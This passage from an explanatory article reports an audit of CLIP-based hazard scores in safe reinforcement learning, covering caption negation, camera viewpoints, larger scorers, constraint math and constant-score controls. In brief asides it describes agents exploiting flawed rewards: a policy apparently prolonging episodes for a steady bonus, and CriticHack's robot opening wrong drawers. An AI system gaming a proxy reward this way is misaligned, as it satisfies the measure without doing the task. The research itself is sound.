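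Negating the captions made almost no difference. Within an episode, scores from the original and negated captions had an average correlation of 0.95. The weakness of embeddings with negation, mentioned earlier, therefore also affects this safety score. The result for the absurd captions is less certain, because its interval just includes zero. The unrelated captions reversed the effect, as one would expect if the frames were becoming less like a racetrack.

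Another test removes the contrast between safety and danger. It averages the embeddings of all eight captions to get a common direction, which represents what the captions share. Similarity to this direction fell by 0.42 standard deviations across nine policies, or 73% of the 0.58 drop in the original score.

It would be wrong to conclude that 73% of the original score consists of this shared component. If $\bar t$ is the average of all eight embeddings, each caption's embedding can be written as $\bar t+\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is what is specific to that caption. With four captions in each group, subtraction cancels the shared part:

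$$\frac14\sum_{\text{safe}}(\bar t+\delta_i)-\frac14\sum_{\text{danger}}(\bar t+\delta_i)=\frac14\sum_{\text{safe}}\delta_i-\frac14\sum_{\text{danger}}\delta_i$$

The 73% therefore shows that a score that makes no reference to danger drops almost as much before contact. It doesn't explain why the margin drops, since the margin would stay the same if the safe and danger similarities fell equally. For the margin to drop, the safe similarity must fall further.

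The division into safe and danger captions matters somewhat. Of the 70 ways to split the eight captions into two groups of four, the original split produced the third-largest drop. But the two splits that produced larger drops both mixed safe and danger captions.

The researchers also checked simpler explanations. The margin dropped much more than each of four measures of how unusual a frame was, so it is more than a general novelty signal. They could not show that it dropped more than variation in pixel values or edge density, two basic image statistics that require neither captions nor a pretrained model.

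### The same moment from four cameras

A reliable hazard score should still detect a hazard when the camera changes, provided the hazard remains visible. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same moments from four viewpoints, so the driving and the contacts were identical. They also tested two other simulated tasks, CarButton1 and PointGoal1, with captions written for each. Asterisks mark intervals that exclude zero.

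| Task | Driver's view | Chase camera | Near overhead | Far overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | −0.45* | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| CarButton1 | −0.22* | −0.15* | −0.22* | −0.12 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.58* | −0.36* |

In FormulaOne, only the driver's view gave a clear signal. The researchers had predicted the same pattern for the other two tasks, but it appeared in neither. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator whose frames show the traffic from above, they examined 416 contacts and found no clear change at any of the times they checked around each one.

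They then tested whether visibility could explain the differences. PointGoal1's hazards are discs two centimeters high, which are hard to see from ground level. They raised the discs to 60 centimeters, which didn't affect the robot's movements because robots pass through these hazards. The gap between the ground-level and overhead views barely changed.

An engineer therefore cannot use these results to choose a camera and expect the score to work. The score failed when only the camera view changed, although a new view might seem the easiest of the six kinds of generalization for a model pretrained on millions of varied pictures.

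### Scorers whose danger score does rise

The tests above use a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. When the researchers tried a larger version, ViT-L/14, its danger score rose before contact, as a hazard detector's should. They also tested Qwen2-VL-7B, a generative model, by asking it whether each frame showed what a caption described and recording the probability of "yes". Two of the tests replaced the eight captions with two short labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision".

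| Scorer | Text | Safe score | Danger score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Eight captions | −0.53* | −0.23 | −0.85* |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Two labels | −0.18 | +0.39* | −0.69* |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Eight captions | +0.14 | +0.84* | −0.71* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Eight captions | −0.59* | +0.29* | −0.52* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Two labels | −0.41* | +0.23 | −0.35* |

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference mainly to how well each encoder separates the two groups of captions. In ViT-B/32, a safe caption is on average as similar to a danger caption as to another safe caption (0.883 for both), so the two scores tend to move together. ViT-L/14 separates the groups more, with an average similarity of 0.794 between them and at least 0.808 within each.

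ViT-L/14's rise was also the most reliable. It remained clear in all 200 repetitions with different comparison moments, versus 72% for Qwen2-VL with eight captions. But the researchers ran the hazard-distance and caption-rewriting tests only with ViT-B/32, so the paper's title applies only to that small encoder. Larger encoders such as ViT-L/14 may detect hazards, or they may respond to some other feature of a car in trouble.

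### Why an average cannot give a warning

Even a perfect hazard detector can be wasted by the algorithm that uses it. In the September method, the danger score affects the Lagrange multiplier only through its average over many episodes. Suppose that a training algorithm adds a signal $u$, multiplied by a positive weight $b$, to the true cost $c$ and limits the total to $d$:

$$\mathbb E[c]+b\,\mathbb E[u]\le d$$

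Now suppose that, for every possible policy, the average signal is a linear function of the average cost, $\mathbb E[u]=\alpha\,\mathbb E[c]+\beta$. Substituting this into the limit gives:

$$(1+b\alpha)\,\mathbb E[c]+b\beta\le d\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb E[c]\le\frac{d-b\beta}{1+b\alpha}$$

The last step requires $1+b\alpha > 0$. The result is an ordinary constraint on the true cost with a different budget, so the designer could have permitted the same policies by changing only the budget.

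For example, suppose a perfect alarm sounds for exactly 20 steps before every collision, and each collision has a cost of 1. An episode with three collisions has 60 alarm steps, so $\alpha=20$ and $\beta=0$. With a weight of 0.05 and a limit of 25, the new budget is $25/(1+0.05\times20)=12.5$. Although the alarm predicts every collision, averaging it has the same effect on the constraint as halving the budget.

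In the September experiments, the effect was far smaller. The multiplier stops changing when

$$(J_C-d)+\eta_2(\bar c_{\text{vlm}}-\tau)=0$$

where $\bar c_{\text{vlm}}$ is the average danger score, $\tau$ is a reference level and $\eta_2$ is a weight. With a danger score of 0.624, a reference level of 0.5 and a weight of 0.01, the budget falls from 25 to about 24.999.

The general result requires the linear relationship to hold for every policy that the constraint could permit, and Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether it holds for real scores. The result also covers only which policies are allowed, not how quickly an agent finds a good one. TTCT gives its agents a cost at each step, so they can learn which actions lead to violations even if the total cost amounts to a stricter budget.

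### Replacing the score with a constant

In the September paper, policies trained with the CLIP bonus had fewer catastrophes, defined as episodes whose cost exceeds four times the budget, on the hardest MetaDrive setting. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether this gain depended on the confidence score by training new policies with $\kappa$ fixed at 0.85, its average value. In another version, they replayed scores from a different episode, which fluctuated realistically but had no connection to the current frame.

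| Confidence used in training | Training runs | Episodes with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No vision-language model | 10 | 28.1% |
| CLIP score for the current frame | 10 | 19.2% |
| Constant 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
| CLIP scores from another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

The constant produced the lowest rate. Its improvement over training without the model was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. The constant and the real score did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), though the researchers note that this does not prove the two are equivalent.

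They conclude that the gain can arise without visual information that changes from frame to frame. This may slightly overstate the result. In the September method, the bonus is the confidence $\kappa$ multiplied by the frame's similarity to the safe captions. If the October agents used the same formula, fixing $\kappa$ left that similarity in place. The control would then show only that the policy does not need frame-by-frame confidence, and the policy could still be using other visual information.

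That similarity may vary too little to matter much. An agent that receives nearly the same bonus at every step has a reason to prolong the episode, for instance by driving slowly. The September results in this setting are consistent with that explanation, since 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP bonus had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

The researchers also found errors in their testing software that could mislead others who use it. The simulator mapped test scenarios that were meant to be new back to the ones available in training, so the rates in the table do not measure performance on new roads. In nine other runs, the bonus made up more than 99% of the reward recorded in the training logs. Anyone comparing those logs with a policy trained without the bonus would have seen a much higher reward because of the bonus, not because of better driving.

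### How far the findings extend

Both papers are preprints by the same two researchers at Iowa State University. They found these problems in their own method, which makes the audit more credible, but no independent group appears to have published a replication or a reply as of early October 2026. The tests cover four simulated environments and three scorers, and most of the evidence about mechanism comes from one encoder in one racing task.

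Some estimates also changed considerably as the researchers added data. The drop in the driver's view was 0.80 standard deviations with three policies and 0.45 with ten. The hazard-distance test used only three policies because the researchers had not logged hazard positions for the others. The findings also may not apply to competent drivers. In the September paper, no policy completed any of the seven stages of the hardest FormulaOne track. If the audited policies drove as badly, their view before a crash may have differed from the usual racetrack view more often than a skilled driver's would.

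Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with rewards in *CriticHack*. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a model called Robometer to score images of each attempt. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own success signal instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before that training.

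Robometer was good at distinguishing successes from failures overall, but barely better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. This is independent evidence that a mistake in what a visual score measures can go unnoticed when performance rises. It does not replicate the CLIP result, because Luo and colleagues studied task rewards and a model built for robots.

### Trained and frozen grounding

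Tetteh and Fleming contrast their frozen score with the 2021 interpreter by Yang and colleagues, which learned from the environment's cost. The interpreter's mistakes raised its training loss, so it learned to relate language to the observations its agent would receive. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from other sources, and the September method has no way to correct it if "about to crash into the barrier" mainly matches pictures of racetracks.

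In the grid version of HazardWorld, that correction required the correct answer for every cell in view, and in both versions it covered only the hazards that appeared in training. A frozen model needs no such labels and accepts a caption about any hazard, but its score may not track that hazard. The two approaches have also been tested on very different problems. POLCO received codes for the contents of grid cells or, in the robot task, a list of positions, velocities and lidar distances, so it never had to recognize a barrier in an image. Tetteh and Fleming did not train an interpreter on FormulaOne, so the contrast explains a difference in design but does not show that a trained model would do better there.

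Researchers could test this by keeping CLIP's image encoder frozen, training a small network on its output with the simulator's collision labels, and repeating the audit. If the new score responded most strongly to nearby hazards, that would mean the images contained the necessary information but the comparison with captions failed to extract it. ShieldVLA's calibration on labeled episodes is a weaker correction, because if the total danger score is higher for a safe frame than for an unsafe one, moving the threshold cannot correct their order.

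Parts of the audit would also work on the text-based labelers from 2024. Lou and colleagues could replace "do not enter water" with "you may enter water" and check whether the predicted cost disappears. If the cost stays the same, the labeler would penalize an agent for entering water even though its owner had allowed it.
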